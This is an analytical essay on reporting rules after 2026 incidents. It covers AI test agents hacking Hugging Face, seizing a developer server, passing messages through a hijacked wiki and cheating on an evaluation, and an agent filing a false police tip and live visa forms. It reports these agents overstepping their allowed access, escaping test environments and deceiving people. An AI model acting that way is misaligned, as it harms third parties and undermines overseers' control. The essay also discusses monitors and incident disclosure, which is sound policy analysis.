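The three incidents did very different amounts of harm. The agents took internal data and four private code repositories from Hugging Face. Fortune reported in October that the police had marked as spam the false tip described in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The visa applications were incomplete, and the State Department processed none of them.

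### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI's discovery of the problem is hard to place at a single moment because the company had several earlier chances to see what its agents were doing. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

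On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline that day and reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July. It restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face began four days later. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand how much the agents were communicating.

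OpenAI still did not suspect that it was involved after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July, six days after the break-in had ended, agents attacking OpenAI's own systems triggered an alert, and only the investigation that followed revealed the connection to the break-in. OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out if those agents had not attacked its systems, but Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server and would probably have contacted the company soon.

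In September, outside investigators reported that OpenAI agents had probed Hugging Face weeks before the July breach, according to The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026). OpenAI's own report describes activity on the platform in May, but the company says it has no evidence connecting that activity to the breach.

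### When the reports would have been due

The laws' deadlines run from different events, such as a reasonable belief or a formal determination. For the Hugging Face incident, the plausible starting dates are 5 July, when OpenAI knew that agents had taken over one of its servers, and 20 July, when it linked its agents to the break-in.

| Rule | Due if the clock started on 5 July | Due if it started on 20 July |
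|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois (not yet in force), 72 hours | 8 July | 23 July |
| EU code, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 10 July | 25 July |
| California, 15 days | 20 July | 4 August |

If the deadlines ran from 20 July, OpenAI met them all by publishing on 21 July. If they ran from 5 July, a report within 72 hours would have reached an authority three days before the break-in, and a report within five days would have arrived the day before it. California's 15-day deadline would have expired a week after the break-in ended.

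This is the best argument for short deadlines that the 2026 incidents offer, but a short deadline would have helped only if two more things had been true. The law would have had to count an agent's takeover of its developer's own server as an incident, and the state laws mostly require that someone be hurt first. An official would also have had to read the report within a day or so and tell OpenAI not to restart its tests, although OpenAI's own staff thought the problem was fixed. An authority that took a week to open the report would have read it during or after the attack.

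If the laws had covered the false tip, Anthropic would have missed the 72-hour and five-day limits. Even if it found the tip on 30 September, the latest date that fits "late September", those limits would have expired on 3 and 5 October, before it told the police. It would have met a 15-day limit if it found the tip on or after 22 September.

### Below the threshold

The length of the deadline did not matter in most of these cases because the incidents were not serious enough to trigger it. Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition in the three state laws.

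Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked the Hugging Face break-in against that definition. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the only category left was a model that deceives its developer. That category has three conditions, and the break-in had to meet all of them:

- *The model used deceptive techniques against its developer.* The agents cheated on OpenAI's test, but they may simply have used every means they had. In July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide it.
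- *It did so outside a test designed to provoke the behavior.* This is arguably true, because OpenAI was testing hacking skill on a set task and had not planned an attack on a real company.
- *The incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.* Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest to satisfy, since the break-in was a long way from mass injury.

Their broader objection is that a company often can't tell whether an agent was deceptive, or what its behavior implies about future risk, until somebody has investigated. So the law requires a report only after an investigation has produced results, even though the report might be what starts the investigation. This objection seems right, and a shorter deadline would make the problem worse.

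The false tip is further from the threshold because it deceived a police department, and the state definition covers only deception of the developer. The visa forms deceived nobody in particular and hurt no one. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will not cover such cases either, because none of the three involved a high-risk system. But Hoefer thinks the visa forms look like a control incident under the voluntary federal practices, because the model was told to use a practice form and went on to use a live one. The false tip probably qualifies too.

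Older disclosure rules also left gaps. Data-breach laws apply to the organization that lost the data, which in July was Hugging Face, and the SEC's four-day rule applies to listed companies. A company that sees alarming behavior in testing may have no clear duty to tell anyone if no data was exposed and no consumers or investors were harmed (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*).

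Congress could easily repeat the mistake. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the break-in as an example of the danger. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the bill would require reports only of events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The break-in happened during a structured test. The draft was dated 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the incident, which probably explains the mismatch.

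### Reportable in Europe, perhaps only this time

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face case was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Whether a similar case would be reportable depends on the model involved and the harm it did.

The duty to report begins once a developer has put a model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI attributes most of the break-in to a research prototype that it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on the market, also took part, though in a test version with fewer safeguards. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a good argument that it owed the EU no report. This gap is unfortunate because companies test their strongest models before release, often with safeguards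 switched off to see what the models can do.

Whether the harm qualifies as a serious incident is also open to dispute. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition arguably leaves out the break-in, because it caused no death, infrastructure failure or serious damage to property. The Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance is not binding. OpenAI had a reason to report the break-in either way, because it has signed the EU code, which covers such breaches.

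The reporting duty is looser for less damaging incidents. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages, writing roughly 18,000 posts. They stole nothing, so no fixed deadline clearly applied, but OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission anyway. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed this but refused to say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", as the Act requires.

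### Forty-four hours

The agents first obtained internal information from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. The last large theft that OpenAI lists came at 00:54 on 13 July, about 44 hours later. Even if a 72-hour deadline had started at the first theft, it would have expired more than a day after the last one.

Only Hugging Face's own defenders acted fast enough to make a difference. They detected the intrusion with the help of AI, closed it off and then used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, which they say took hours instead of days. The first commercial models they tried refused the work because the safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the defenders switched to an open-weight model on their own machines.

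OpenAI acted quickly on the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. But by then its agents had gained control of more of OpenAI's systems and, three minutes earlier, had finished one of their assigned tasks. OpenAI reported all work with that family of models shut down by 23 July, stopped training and running the prototype on 25 July, and found and shut down one more version on 29 July. It therefore took OpenAI ten days from the alert to stop every copy it knew of. A report filed at 72 hours would have described an incomplete halt, which is useful for an authority to know.

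By the time OpenAI told Hugging Face, the victim had already contained the attack. Notice was more useful to the owners of four other services, whom OpenAI contacted directly after finding that the agents had also used four accounts there. The AI laws require notice to authorities but not to the affected organization, so the Philadelphia police learned of the false tip only because Anthropic chose to tell them.

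Most of the delay came before the companies noticed the incidents, and both have since put more effort into noticing sooner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that detects when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The program blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. If it works, it will protect potential victims better than any reporting deadline could. It might not have caught the false tip, because filling in a public web form does not look much like an escape. In October, Anthropic also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, which is a blunter way to deal with such cases.

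OpenAI is writing rules on which behaviors staff must escalate, who must respond and who can order a pause. Those rules might have led someone to overrule the advice to keep going if they had been in place on 27 June.

### What the authorities did with the reports

On 31 July a European Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents privately before announcing them, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. The Commission could not yet compel either company to act, because its enforcement powers over these developers began on 2 August. From then on it could require fixes, ask a company to withdraw a model in serious cases, and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The Next Web put the unit with these powers at 36 people.

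The later steps on the Hugging Face case, counted from OpenAI's publication on 21 July, were:

| Days later | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 | Reports that 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records |
| 85 | The Commission reveals that it has sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information |
| 118 | California sues OpenAI |
| 136 | Reports that the Commission plans formal investigations of both companies |

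*15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) describes the preservation letter, which was probably the most time-sensitive of these steps because records can disappear while officials decide what to do. The letter also takes little effort to send.

The AI Office sent its requests because it judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that formal investigations could open that month. Some lawyers still doubt that the Act applies to this kind of testing.

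California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The suit is therefore more about how OpenAI ran its tests than when it reported them.

Whether these responses were too slow depends on what faster ones would have achieved. The attack was over and OpenAI had shut the prototype down, so taking time to investigate carefully did little harm. A warning to other developers to check their own test environments might have been urgent, but none of these steps provided one. Anthropic checked its own without being ordered to. On 30 July, after reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity tests, it announced that its models had also got into real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). OpenAI had published its account nine days earlier,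 which may well have prompted the review or hastened its publication.

American officials reacted faster to the October disclosures. On the day Anthropic published, the White House demanded immediate reporting, and three federal agencies issued their voluntary practices a week later. Philadelphia police officials met Anthropic's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. The complaint was mostly about detection, which the new federal demand does not address.

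### Should companies be left to volunteer?

Companies voluntarily disclosed more in 2026 than a sceptic would expect. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public the next day. California's form would have required four items, but OpenAI eventually published a timeline accurate to the minute. The timeline included the on-call staff's advice on 27 June, which no outsider could have discovered. OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risk, examine the agents' behavior independently. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed the visa forms and the false tip, which outsiders might never have traced to it.

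OpenAI's first post, labelled preliminary, also shows that a quick report need not be bad. OpenAI (2026) corrected and extended it a week later, after the company had found the four other accounts. Public pressure helped bring out the remaining details. Three days after the disclosure, the company still would not say when it would publish them, and Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding them.

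But OpenAI had little choice about disclosing the break-in, because Hugging Face had already published its account and had evidence pointing to OpenAI. Companies were slower to disclose incidents that outsiders had not yet noticed. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked. In the German wiki case, outside researchers found the agents, and OpenAI's leaders had known about them for weeks before the company confirmed the incident.

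A reporting deadline would have helped most in the Australian case, because the month-long delay came after OpenAI discovered the incident. A 72-hour limit would have brought the news about four weeks sooner, and a 15-day limit about two weeks sooner. OpenAI has apologized and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. A law requiring a short notice within three days would prohibit such a delay, provided that it covered the incident.

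Relying on voluntary disclosure also puts the more open companies at a disadvantage, because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, a developer that publishes freely attracts more scrutiny than one that stays quiet. OpenAI has published more than anyone and now faces a state lawsuit over the same events. The Commission tries to reduce this risk by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but this does not stop anyone from using the facts in the report.

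Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report a wider range of incidents but allow more time for many of them, including cases like Hugging Face, so that engineers can deal with the problem first. Where a full report would get in the way, a simple notice would do until the incident is over. The July timeline supports this two-step approach, since OpenAI sent a notice in a day but needed weeks for the full account. It gives less support to a relaxed deadline for the notice, because a few sentences from OpenAI to Hugging Face were enough for the two companies to confirm within hours that they were investigating the same attack.
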